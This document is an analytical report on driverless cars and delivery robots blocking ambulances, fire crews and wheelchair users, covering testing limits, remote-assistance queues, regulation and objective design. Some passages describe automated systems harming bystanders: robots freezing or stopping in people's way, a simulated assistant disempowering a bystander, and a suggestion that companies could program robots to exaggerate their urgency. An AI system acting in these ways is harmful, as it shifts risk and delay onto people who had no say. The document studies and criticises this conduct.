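Much less is public about tests of delivery robots. Pittsburgh made Starship meet with an accessibility program before granting permits, and Starship later described its testing with disability organizations as thorough. Chicago's permits require companies to report injuries once the robots are running. A useful record would also show how many wheelchair users encountered a robot in a narrow space and how long each waited.

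Companies have also withheld some of the most relevant figures on driverless cars. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to answer. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo conceded at a state conference in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" during the blackout. Waymo treated the number of stops as confidential, then released it three weeks later. At the San Francisco hearing in March, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or to say when that capacity would grow, according to SFCTA (2026). Outsiders can't check whether Waymo had enough staff for an emergency without knowing how often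 remote staff help its cars.

### Too few encounters to reveal a rare failure

A pilot program can run for months without a robot meeting a wheelchair user in a narrow space. In that case, a record with no incidents is weak evidence that the robots won't block wheelchair users.

Suppose a robot has the same unknown chance *p* of blocking each wheelchair user it meets, and one encounter doesn't affect the next. The chance that it blocks nobody in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

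(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. A robot that blocked no one in 100 encounters with wheelchair users could still be blocking 3% of those it meets.

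The last column of the table assumes, as a hypothetical figure, that one in 200 of the people a robot meets uses a wheelchair.

| To show that the robot blocks fewer than | Encounters with wheelchair users, none blocked | People the robot must meet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6,000,000 |

If 25 robots, about as many as Starship had in Pittsburgh, each met 100 people a day, they would need 240 days to meet 600,000. If one in ten encounters with wheelchair users happened where the sidewalk was too narrow to pass, recording 3,000 such encounters would take more than six and a half years. A single failure would raise the requirement from 3,000 encounters to about 4,700. A major software update could make the earlier encounters poor evidence about the new version.

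Cruise's early California permit allowed its taxi service to run only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., when few pedestrians were about, and at under 30 miles an hour (Fortune, 2022). Those limits made sense for preventing serious crashes, but they also kept the cars away from children, the people the company most needed to learn about. Internal documents obtained by The Intercept, a news site, described "low exposure" to children and therefore "very few events to estimate risk from" (Gizmodo, 2023).

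However, a company can use dummies to test how its cars respond to people they rarely encounter. Cruise did this with a toddler-sized dummy, and one of its cars detected the dummy but still hit it at nearly 30 miles an hour. The company's communications director replied that its driverless operations had "always performed higher than a human benchmark," according to Newsio (2023). Even if that was true on average, the cars could have been worse than human drivers around children, because encounters with children made up such a small part of the average.

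A delivery company could similarly pay wheelchair users to meet its robots. If each staged encounter took five minutes, 3,000 of them would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work for one tester and one robot. The result would apply only to the kinds of sidewalk, wheelchair and movement the company staged, but this would be far better than waiting for its robots to meet 600,000 pedestrians by chance.

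A small number of test encounters can easily miss a fault that occurs once in a thousand, but should reveal a common one. A robot that blocks half the wheelchair users it meets has a 97% chance of blocking at least one of the first five. The Pittsburgh robot waited on a ramp because of a mapping error, so it may have blocked nearly everyone who needed the ramp while it stood there. Too few encounters is therefore a poor explanation for why testing missed the error. Sending a wheelchair user, or anyone who could recognize a ramp, to each mapped waiting point should have exposed it.

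A shortage of test miles is an even poorer explanation for why testing missed the problems with fire crews. If incidents with fire crews had been as frequent during Waymo's 3.5 million early miles as they were in San Francisco in 2023, there would have been nearly 60. The actual number was probably lower, because not all of those miles were in dense cities and safety drivers would have prevented many incidents.

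### Staff who cleared the way during tests

When a safety driver sees an ambulance in the mirror and pulls over during a test, nobody learns how long the car would have stayed in the way on its own. The same is true when a handler nudges a delivery robot off a ramp.

California's definition of a disengagement covered a test driver who had to take over immediately for safety, so some of these takeovers should have appeared in the yearly reports. But a driver who moved over before the situation became urgent might not have had to report it. Even a recorded takeover lasts only a few seconds and doesn't show how much delay it prevented. A company could estimate that delay by simulating the scene without the driver's action, though it would have to model an ambulance crew looking for another way around.

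The explanation fits the timing in Pittsburgh, where complaints emerged in October, after the handlers had left. It fits later driverless cars less well. Companies drove nearly 4.2 million test miles in California without a driver between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California State Assembly. With nobody in the car to clear the way, any blockage would have been obvious. San Francisco's firefighters had also been reporting such blockages since at least early 2023. The presence of staff during tests can explain why the first blockages came as a surprise, but Waymo had known about the problem for three years by the time one of its cars blocked the ambulance in Austin.

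The 50,000-mile rule doesn't solve this problem, because the state counts miles driven with a safety driver aboard, who can take over when the car stops. A better test might have the driver leave a stopped car alone for a set time, perhaps 30 seconds, unless somebody was in danger. On a closed course with a borrowed ambulance, the driver could wait as long as the car took to move.

Remote agents also cover for a car's limitations, and they keep doing so after launch. With a small fleet, an agent can answer each car within seconds, so a car that relies on help can look almost as capable as one that doesn't. Markey (2026) acknowledged in a letter to federal regulators that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. It is hard for a tester to find out what happens when that backup is missing.

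### Stops that counted as successes

The official measures before launch mostly covered crashes, disengagements and traffic law. Under California's old definition, a disengagement meant that the self-driving system had switched off because it had failed or because someone's safety required it. If a car stopped in front of a fire engine and waited for advice with its system still running, that was not a crash and did not necessarily count as a disengagement.

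Companies don't publish how they score their own tests, so there is only indirect evidence that they treated stops as safe. Waymo told its state regulator that cars waiting for confirmation at dark traffic signals stay put because they are designed to handle uncertainty "cautiously." Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that a car that loses contact with its remote staff often enters a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off to the side of the road. His office pointed out that this assumes the car can get off the road without help. A car stopped across the middle of Nueces Street is in a stable state, just as it would be at the curb, but it doesn't leave room for an ambulance.

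Suppose a company runs two versions of its software through 1,000 simulated scenes. Version A stops in 50 of them and hits nothing. Version B stops in 10 and scrapes one parked car. If the company counts only collisions, it will choose A, even if 20 of A's stops blocked an ambulance. A might still be the right choice, depending on how severe the scrape and the delays were. But the company can't weigh the delays unless it included ambulances in the scenes and measured how long they were held up.

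Of the five explanations, this one fits the widest range of cases. The robot that halted a foot from Haben Girma's guide dog and the robot on the Pittsburgh ramp both avoided a collision. Recording who had to wait would also have made the other weaknesses easier to find, because more test miles and more varied pedestrians are of limited use without those records. But this explanation can't account for the cars that drove toward hoses or into fallen wires, because even a tester looking only for collisions should have marked them down.

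### Remote help that ran short at scale

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026, when the fleet had 3,000 cars. They included a US-based team with extra training in dealing with emergency crews and collisions. Because agents respond only when a car sends a request, a small staff can serve a large fleet as long as the cars don't all send requests at once.

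Suppose 1,500 cars ask for help at the same moment, and all 70 agents are free and spend two minutes on each request. The agents would need about 43 minutes to get through the 3,000 minutes of work, and the average car would wait more than 20 minutes for an answer. With the same staff, a test fleet of 50 cars would have no queue, even if every car asked at once.

None of these inputs is a measurement of the San Francisco blackout. The 1,500 is close to the number of long stops that Waymo reported over 11 hours, which isn't the number of requests, and the stops didn't all begin together. The staffing figure dates from two months later. Some agents would have been busy with cars in other cities, which would make the wait longer. But Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports that Waymo has said its cars resolve most requests themselves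 before a human responds, which would make the wait shorter.

Seventy agents could probably have handled the total amount of work. Waymo's cars crossed a little over 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if they had asked for two minutes of help at every one, 70 agents could have done the work in three hours and 20 minutes, less than a third of the time the outage was at its height. For a long queue to form, the requests must have come in bunches, taken much longer than two minutes, or reached far fewer than 70 available agents. At two minutes each, 70 agents can answer 35 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, there is hardly any queue, but if 40 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour it holds 300 cars and a wait of nearly nine minutes. A system can therefore work well in several small outages and then fail in a slightly larger one.

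Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). That is mostly right, although Waymo's software sent the requests.

Markey's staff focused more on where the agents are. Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where a message between car and agent typically takes 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. That delay is too short to explain why a car stood at a dark traffic signal for several minutes, though it could matter if an agent had to respond to something moving.

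Road tests with a small fleet could not have revealed the queue, but Waymo could have found it before the blackout. It could have sent its operations center 1,500 simulated requests on a quiet night, much as website operators test their servers with artificial traffic before a big sale. It could also have done the division above. After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which suggests that it didn't have one before.

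Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and would need nearly 470 agents on duty to keep the February ratio of agents to cars. It may need fewer if the cars request help less often. But the ratio matters most in a disaster, when the usual rate of requests poorly predicts how many agents are needed.

One machine was enough to get in the way on Hayes Street, on Nueces Street or on any curb ramp, so scale doesn't explain those cases.

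### Who was consulted, and about what

Three days before the state voted to let Cruise and Waymo expand in August 2023, San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told state commissioners that it had been "a one-way conversation until very recently." Mission Local reported that she said firefighters had spent half an hour dealing with a disoriented car during one operation.

At the same meeting, the companies described their training for first responders. Waymo had trained more than 900 of the city's police officers and firefighters and put a code on its cars that first responders could scan to call the company. Cruise had a video on how to disable a car, a job that takes three or four people. Deputy fire chief Darius Luttropp replied that firefighters often don't have a phone at an emergency scene, and that the companies "need to be trained on how to interact with us." Nicole Jones,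 a police commander, objected that California had authorized 41 companies, which could mean 41 phone numbers and 41 procedures.

Waymo had talked to first responders since before its launch, and by 2024 it was using their advice to develop detection of sirens and hand signals. But much of the early effort went into teaching crews to deal with a stopped car, while the crews wanted cars that would get out of their way. Asking what firefighters can do at a scene without a phone would have exposed the scanning code's weakness before it was printed.

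Disabled people had still less formal influence on driverless cars. California's 2018 rules required companies to tell local authorities where and when they would test, and to give police a plan. The Assembly's summary of those rules lists no requirement to tell disability organizations anything. Pittsburgh insisted on a meeting about delivery robots, but a robot still waited on a ramp there.

The Pittsburgh case suggests that consultation alone would not have solved the problem. A wheelchair user at a meeting can explain why ramps must stay clear, but can't see a mapping error at Forbes and Bigelow. Finding that error takes a test on the street, and acting on it takes the authority to postpone the launch if the robot fails. San Francisco's fire department had found many faults by August 2023 but had no authority to stop the expansion.

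### The federal letter of July 2026

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about the cars' interference with first responders. He first praised the technology's "immense potential" and listed what the agency had done to help, including "slashing redundant red tape." He then called the interference unacceptable and a "recent, disturbing trend" (NHTSA, 2026).

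Morrison called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency". This kind of hazard can exist even when every part works as designed. To find it, a company has to ask whether the design can handle an emergency scene, because checks for broken sensors or crashed programs won't reveal it. Morrison also wrote that such a failure "ceases to be a minor software anomaly" once a car impedes an emergency vehicle, and he denied that emergency scenes are rare or extreme "edge cases."

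That denial is well founded for emergency scenes as a class, since a large city has hundreds of emergency calls a day, though it is less obviously true of each particular scene. A car halfway through a U-turn beside a mass shooting is in an unusual position, and Koopman told Axios that machine learning is at its worst in novel situations, where people usually manage to get by. But a tester can split most scenes into familiar parts, such as a siren behind the car, a hose on the road, or an officer waving. A company that never tested those parts can't blame the unusual combination. Not every case was unusual, either. In late May, a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked a route that fire trucks were using to reach a burning apartment building, according to local reports cited by Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

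The letter asked developers to focus immediately on the problem and told them to expect to present solutions at meetings by the end of the month. Morrison reserved the right to use the agency's enforcement powers but announced no penalty. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo as the obvious target and noted that NHTSA hadn't opened a safety investigation into the issue, though it often does for similar concerns. Waymo declined to comment. The agency was already investigating Waymo over cars that passed stopped school buses and one that struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica.

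In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, NHTSA said it had begun developing national competency standards for driverless cars and drafting its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. Thousands of the cars were already on the road. Federal rules had not required any of them to pass a test of how they behave near a fire engine, so there was no federal check for the failures Morrison described.

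Disabled people appear in the letter once, as passengers whom the technology could help "get where they need to go." Morrison didn't mention curb ramps or crosswalks. The letter doesn't cover delivery robots, and its argument about edge cases doesn't fully apply to them. A single robot may rarely meet a wheelchair user on a narrow ramp, but its developer knows before launch that wheelchair users need the ramp and can test for that encounter.

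### Could these faults have appeared only in real use?

Waymo told its regulator that the blackout presented "a novel challenge" for its fleet. Its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, and no city would let a company switch off a third of its traffic signals for a test. This explanation has some merit, because simulations contain only what their programmers think of, people behave differently around a robot they have seen 50 times, and a large fleet can jam in ways that a single car can't. Some faults will appear only after launch, even if the company is careful.

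The limits of testing excuse some of these failures more than others. Companies could have predicted the queue for remote help with arithmetic. Mark Chaney's standoff with a robot in West Hollywood was harder to foresee because he and the robot were each reacting to the other, but an afternoon of tests with scooter riders overtaking robots might well have produced it. The hose incidents are the least excusable. When a Waymo car crept toward a hose in San Francisco in February 2023, it might have revealed a problem that only real use could expose. But by the time another Waymo car backed over a hose in Austin, the company had had more than two and a half years to turn the first incident into a test.

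After the blackout, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could cut the power and the phone networks together, so cars couldn't even join the queue for help. A company can test for this by disconnecting a few dozen cars on a closed course and seeing where they stop.

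If real use is part of the test, a company should expand in steps and measure blockages at each one. California's old rules didn't require companies to report blockages after launch. The state's utilities commission did require them to attest to some on-road experience before carrying passengers. In January 2026 it asked whether they should do so again when they make major changes to where or how their cars operate. Waymo opposed this, arguing that an established operator had already shown its experience. That argument may be fair for ordinary driving in a new neighborhood, but it is weaker for remote assistance, which came under strain because the fleet had grown too large for the policies of its early years.

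Testing before launch also can't show how later versions will behave. Officials from Austin and San Francisco told federal regulators in a private meeting that Waymo's cars had improved around emergencies and then gotten worse, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which summarizes a Wired report. Requiring each new version to pass tests in a set of emergency scenarios would at least catch a relapse in those scenarios.

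The best argument against much longer testing is that delay would also lead to injuries. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026. If they have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, as the company's figures imply, each week of service prevents about 12. Keeping all of them off the road until they had a perfect record around ambulances would probably do more harm than good. But a load test of the operations center wouldn't have kept any cars off the road, and tests with hoses and hand signals could have run alongside the service. The argument is even weaker for delivery robots, because a few more weeks of staged encounters on curb ramps would mostly have meant that people got their meals another way.

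## How to specify behavior toward people a machine seldom meets

Testing can show that a delivery robot blocks curb ramps, but its developer still has to decide what it should do instead. The developer writes much of that decision into the objective, the formula the software uses to score its options. If the objective averages over all trips, the robot can behave very badly toward people it seldom meets, even if the developer wishes them no harm.

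### How an average hides one trapped person

Suppose a robot can wait for the walk signal either on the curb ramp or a few feet behind it. In this hypothetical example, waiting on the ramp saves 4 seconds per crossing, or about 11 hours over 10,000 crossings, but on one of those crossings the robot traps a wheelchair user in the street.

Let *C* be the cost of trapping someone, measured in seconds of delay. On average, waiting on the ramp changes the cost of a crossing by

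*C*/10,000 − 4

The software chooses the ramp if the result is negative, which happens whenever *C* is below 40,000. If the objective covers only the robot's own delays and collisions, *C* is zero and all 10,000 crossings count as successes. If *C* includes only the time the wheelchair user loses, perhaps two minutes, it is 120, and the savings are more than 300 times the harm. The case for keeping off the ramp therefore depends almost entirely on the danger from traffic, which somebody has to quantify.

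Just after the Pittsburgh ramp incident, Anat Caspi, who directs an accessible technology center at the University of Washington, said in FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* that engineers were "pretty good at avoiding collisions" but not at making robots behave well around people.

Choosing a robot's behavior by its average result protects people less the more rarely the robot meets them. Suppose waiting on the curb ramp saves four seconds per crossing but traps one person in every 100,000 crossings. Waiting there still has the better average unless trapping someone is counted as worse than a delay of 400,000 seconds, or over four and a half days. Wheelchair users could also learn to avoid the blocked route, and the robot would then trap fewer of them, which would make the average for waiting on the ramp even better.

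An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) criticizes conventional risk management for this omission, because it can shift risk from one party to another without anyone's consent. The paper recommends questions from the risk researcher Hansson, such as whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they had a say, and whether the decision-maker profits. The wheelchair user usually gains nothing from the delivery and had no say in where the robot waits, while the company that chose the spot saves 4 seconds each time.

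### A heavier penalty

The simplest repair is to add a large penalty for trapping someone. If *w* is the penalty in seconds and *p* is the software's estimate of the chance of trapping someone on this crossing, the robot minimizes

expected delay + *w* × *p*

With *w* at a million and *p* at one in 10,000, waiting on the ramp adds a penalty of 100 seconds and saves only 4, so the robot waits behind the ramp. The formula still allows the robot to wait on the ramp when *p* is much smaller, as on an empty street at 3 a.m., and it lets the software weigh one danger against another.

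The main weakness of this penalty is that it works only if *p* is roughly right. If the camera tends to miss wheelchairs and the software estimates the chance of trapping someone at one in 500,000, the penalty is 2 seconds and the robot takes the ramp. Raising *w* to a billion would fix that, but a one-in-a-million chance would then carry a penalty of 1,000 seconds, and the robot might wait 17 minutes to avoid it. No value of *w* is obviously correct, and the company that sets it also pays for the delays.

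### A hard constraint

Under a hard constraint, the robot minimizes delay but must always meet a condition, such as never waiting on a ramp. Because the ramps are on its map, it can follow this rule without detecting anyone, which is a great advantage with people the software has trouble recognizing. In the example, the constraint adds 4 seconds per crossing.

A condition about outcomes has to be looser, because a robot that must never risk blocking anybody couldn't leave its station. A workable version would cap the chance of blocking someone at a low level. The developer then has to estimate that chance, as with the penalty.

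Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, note that a rule that an AI system must never let people's long-term power decrease is sometimes impossible to satisfy. If every move available to a robot at a crowded corner breaks a rule, the software falls back on its default, which is usually to stop, and the robot could end up blocking the ramp. A hard constraint therefore needs an instruction for cases where it can't be met, such as leaving the ramp by the shortest clear route.

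### A fixed order of priority

A developer could instead set an order of priority, such as emergency crews first, then people who can't go around the machine, then other pedestrians, and the delivery last. The software compares its options on the top priority and considers the next one only to break a tie. Under this rule, called a lexicographic order, no number of 4-second savings can outweigh trapping one wheelchair user.

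The same strict ranking can produce absurd results. Sparing an ambulance a one-second delay would take priority over sparing a wheelchair user ten minutes in traffic. The developer could treat differences of under five seconds as ties, but setting that threshold requires the kind of numerical judgment the ranking was meant to avoid. The software also has to identify who belongs in which rank, and detectors often misclassify people with canes as people without them.

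The usual rule for sidewalk robots is to give way to all humans except when crossing roads. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) calls this inadequate, because a robot may be carrying medicine to a cardiac patient or guiding a blind person. But the article also points out that if urgent cargo gets priority, a company could program its robots to exaggerate their urgency.

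### A cost for reducing what others can do

The last remedy comes from research on side effects, the unintended changes a machine makes while pursuing its goal. Many of the proposed objectives have the form

task reward − β × *d*(actual state, baseline state)

where *d* measures how far the actual state departs from a baseline and β sets how much that matters. In a version called relative reachability, *d* is the average loss in the machine's own ability to reach other states. This discourages a robot from breaking a vase, which it can't undo. It does little for a wheelchair user, because a robot waiting on a ramp can still go everywhere it could before.

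Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, changed whose prospects count. In its simplest form, their objective is

α₁ × the machine's own reward + α₂ × the expected reward of others

In one of their simulations, two agents each have to build a box in a factory with only one key. Agents lose points as time passes, and an agent that can't finish loses 100. The researchers set α₁ to 1 and varied α₂.

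| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| From 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's points more than 1/90 the weight of its own. Even a very small concern for others can prevent a severe harm when preventing it requires little sacrifice.

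On the ramp, however, the wheelchair user probably won't be there. If the software averages over everyone who might come along, a person who appears once in 10,000 crossings counts for one ten-thousandth, and the original problem returns. Alamdari and colleagues also propose replacing the average with the worst case, the lowest reward among all the possibilities:

α₁ × the machine's own reward + α₂ × the lowest possible reward of others

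A robot using this formula would keep off the ramp if there was any chance of a wheelchair user arriving. But a robot could conceivably block somebody almost anywhere on a sidewalk, so if it followed the formula literally, it would have to plan every move around the least likely passerby.

Heitzig and Potham offer something between the average and the worst case. They measure a person's power in bits. Someone who can reliably choose between two outcomes has one bit, and someone with only one outcome left has none. If *I* is each person's number of bits, the total for everyone is

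*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

A larger ξ gives more protection to people with the fewest choices. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to *k* others who have one bit each can offset taking one person's last bit, as long as *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. If ξ is 10, this holds for up to 1,023 others. For it to hold for 10,000, ξ would have to be about 13.3. The result applies to people affected at the same moment, so for 10,000 separate crossings the outcome would also depend on how the formula adds up over time.

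Leaving bystanders out of a machine's objective can hurt them even when nobody means to. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that served one user on a small grid while a bystander pursued separate goals. Compared with an assistant that moved at random, this assistant reduced the bystander's influence over what happened next in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its abilities and objective. Sometimes it stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach or in a narrow gap, much as a delivery robot can block a ramp.

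The researchers then tried an objective that gave the user and the bystander equal weight. In 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, this helped in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user's reward fell considerably. The researchers concluded that there is no objectively correct answer about whom to prioritize.

A poorly chosen baseline can also make this approach fail. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that these methods often compare the machine's effects with what would happen if it took no action. If that means doing nothing from now on, a robot already sitting on the ramp can stay there without penalty. The baseline should instead be the same street without the robot.

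Most of this work has been done only in simulation. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rewarded a simulated robot for preserving people's ability to pursue their goals. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that such measures work only in relatively simple settings, because the software has to observe the state of its surroundings. A robot at a street corner can't detect a wheelchair user behind a parked van. A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by using the measure in advance to compare waiting points on the map by how much room each leaves for other people.

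### Why stopping is a poor default

When caution leaves a robot with nowhere to go, engineers call it the freezing-robot problem. For example, two people might walk toward a robot on an eight-foot path, with their centers three feet apart. Each is 20 inches wide, and the software allows for each drifting up to two feet to either side. Together they could occupy a band 104 inches wide, but the path is only 96 inches wide, so the software may find no safe way through and stop the robot. In practice, both people would probably leave room for it.

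According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), earlier researchers had argued that a robot could freeze even if it knew everyone's exact path, unless its software also modeled how people and robots make room for each other. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) describe software that predicts where a robot might freeze or get in people's way and steers it around that zone. The software reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios, though they tested real robots only indoors.

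Other robots try to get people to move. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes a system that used speech, movement and touch to clear a path. This can work in a crowd that can step aside, but nudging a wheelchair user stuck on a narrow sidewalk would make things worse.

The corresponding default for driverless cars is the minimal risk condition, usually a stop. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents in which stopping or hesitating got in other people's way. In one from 2025, even a small food delivery robot held up a fire truck by hesitating while crossing a road.

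Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe a minimal risk condition as the state with the least risk in the current situation, which may still be unsafe. They found nearly 30 reasons for a car to enter this state, from hardware faults to flash ice, but no detailed rules in regulations or the main standards for getting the car out of it. Their study covers privately owned cars, but robotaxis have the same problem.

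Existing rules are cautious about restarting. European regulations let a fully automated car restart after such a stop only once its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone. An international standard, ISO 23793-1, always requires human interaction before the car resumes. These rules make sense for a car with a broken sensor. But if a car has stopped for an ambulance that can't pass until the car moves, the cause won't go away by itself. Requiring a human also makes the length of the stop depend on staffing, as happened during San Francisco's blackout.

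A stopped machine usually becomes more dangerous the longer it stands still, while the risk of backing up a few feet is the same however long it has waited. Experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) similarly said that a car staying behind another vehicle may pose little risk at first but more if it keeps hesitating. Stopping is often right for the first second or two. After that, the software should compare staying with leaving, which it can do much better if it planned a way out before stopping.

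### Four hard cases

The table shows how each remedy would handle situations that a simple rule might not cover.

| Situation | Heavier penalty | Hard constraint | Fixed priority | Cost for lost options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free space beside the ramp | Takes the cheapest spot, perhaps the ramp | Permits no spot | Gives up the delivery if necessary | Takes the spot that leaves people the most room |
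| Two people with conflicting needs | Depends on the weights | May rule out every move | Depends on the ranking, and can't separate equals | Depends on the weights, or favors whoever would be worse off |
| An officer waves a car through a red light | Obeys if the gesture has enough weight | Refuses, unless the rule has an exception | Obeys if officers rank above signals | May move if the software can tell whom the car is blocking |
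| Someone falsely claims authority | Can allow for doubt | Refuses illegal orders, even genuine ones | Obeys anyone it takes for an officer | Can limit the damage but can't expose the lie |

A constraint works better when the company applies it while planning the route, because it does little good once the robot has reached a corner with nowhere to wait. The robot could wait at a wider place 30 feet back and roll onto the curb ramp only when the signal changes and the ramp is clear. At 4 miles an hour, this would add about five seconds. If there is no such place, the company can send the robot to another crossing or not use robots to serve that corner.

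When pedestrians' needs conflict, a robot should give priority to whoever is in the most immediate danger. Suppose a robot is on a curb ramp as a wheelchair user approaches from the street and a blind pedestrian walks up behind it. Backing away would clear the ramp but put the robot in the blind pedestrian's path. The robot should still back up, slowly and while announcing itself, because only the wheelchair user is in the road. Ranking people by disability would be offensive and wouldn't help much, since either person might be in more trouble on a given day. It is also easier to detect that someone is in the road than to work out what disability they have.

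Giving one person's interests a heavy weight can shift the burden to someone else. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' simulations, an agent that gave a small weight to someone's garden walked around it. When the researchers multiplied that weight by ten, the agent built a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. A robot that cleared the ramp regardless of the effect on others could burden the blind pedestrian in much the same way.

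When an officer waves a car through a red light, a fixed priority for the officer's signal works best, as long as avoiding a collision ranks higher still, so that the car checks for cross traffic before it goes. A penalty for blocking others would be a useful backup. At Sixth and Guadalupe in Austin, a car that couldn't interpret the responders' gestures might still have detected the ambulances lining up behind it, and the penalty would have given it a reason to move.

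**A false claim.** No remedy can work out from a reflective vest alone whether its wearer is an officer. But the software can require more certainty when a mistake would be worse. Let *q* be the chance that the order is genuine, *G* the harm of refusing a genuine order, and *F* the harm of obeying a false one. Obeying is better on average when

*q* > *F*/(*F* + *G*)

If someone tells a car to pull over, obeying an impostor might, for illustration, do a tenth as much harm as refusing a real officer. The car should then obey if there is more than a 9% chance that the person is an officer. If someone waves it through a red light into fast traffic, obeying an impostor might do ten times as much harm as refusing an officer, which raises the threshold to 91%. Pulling over can still cause harm, since a person might stop a robotaxi to threaten its passenger. A digital message from the city's dispatch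 center would be much harder to fake than a gesture.

### Koopman and Widen on who bears the risk

The ramp example is part of a wider dispute about what safety means. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of injury to people. A companion standard, ISO 21448, adds hazards from "functional insufficiencies," the term NHTSA used in its July letter. Under this standard, the specification itself can be at fault, for instance if it omits what a car should do near a fire engine.

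Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that these definitions still give too little weight to harm other than crashes and to who suffers it. They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, one of which would be to reduce total risk, while others could limit the risk to particular groups. They would also count "negative societal externalities" as losses, so blocking an ambulance could be a safety failure even if the car hit nothing.

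Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 15 of 100 deaths were pedestrians before, 30 of 50 would be afterward. They expect many people to find this unacceptable despite the lower total. As a real example of concentrated risk, they note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents San Francisco's fire department reported were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. They acknowledge that the Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, which could explain much of the concentration.

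One suggested rule for keeping emergency vehicles moving is that a driverless car should leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its lights or siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk the car's software estimates. Another would keep driverless cars off a street where an earlier robotaxi has gotten stuck. These rules would be easier to check than a calculation of each car's effect on the whole city.

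Under the rival view, positive risk balance, a car is safe enough if it causes less harm overall than human drivers do. Koopman and Widen say it is the main criterion Waymo and Cruise have promoted. The example above is a strong argument for it, because rejecting the new technology to protect pedestrians would save 15 of them but result in 65 other deaths. Koopman and Widen themselves accept that a constraint might reduce net benefits and possibly even net safety.

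That objection is serious when protecting one group leads to more deaths elsewhere, but it has little force in the ramp case, where the alternative adds only 4 seconds. Most of the blockages in Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Austin resemble the ramp case more than the hypothetical choice between groups of victims, because clearing a lane or answering a hotline sooner wouldn't require accepting more crashes.

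A second objection is that the old definition is flexible enough, because under ISO 26262 whether a risk is unreasonable depends on "societal moral concepts", and society plainly objects to blocked ambulances. Koopman and Widen reply that companies have a strong incentive to choose whichever reading is cheapest to satisfy. Their reply is persuasive, especially because the standard's definition of harm includes only injuries to people.

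Their proposal leaves unclear who decides between constraints when they conflict. A wheelchair user getting out of a robotaxi may need it to stop close to a ramp, while another wheelchair user needs that ramp clear. Both needs are reasonable, and a list of constraints doesn't show which should take priority.

### What ISO 4448 and other standards specify

The most relevant standard for delivery robots is ISO 4448, a planned series from the International Organization for Standardization. Its first part, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. It calls the people around a robot "bystanders", who may be uninvolved, inattentive, unprotected or untrained. It also says that robots have no social rights, although they may sometimes have the right of way.

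The report defines a "shy distance", the minimum distance a robot must try to keep from bystanders. A local authority would set the figure, and rules could then express other distances as multiples of it. For example, two robots might pass each other at half the shy distance, while a robot following a person might have to stay three shy distances back.

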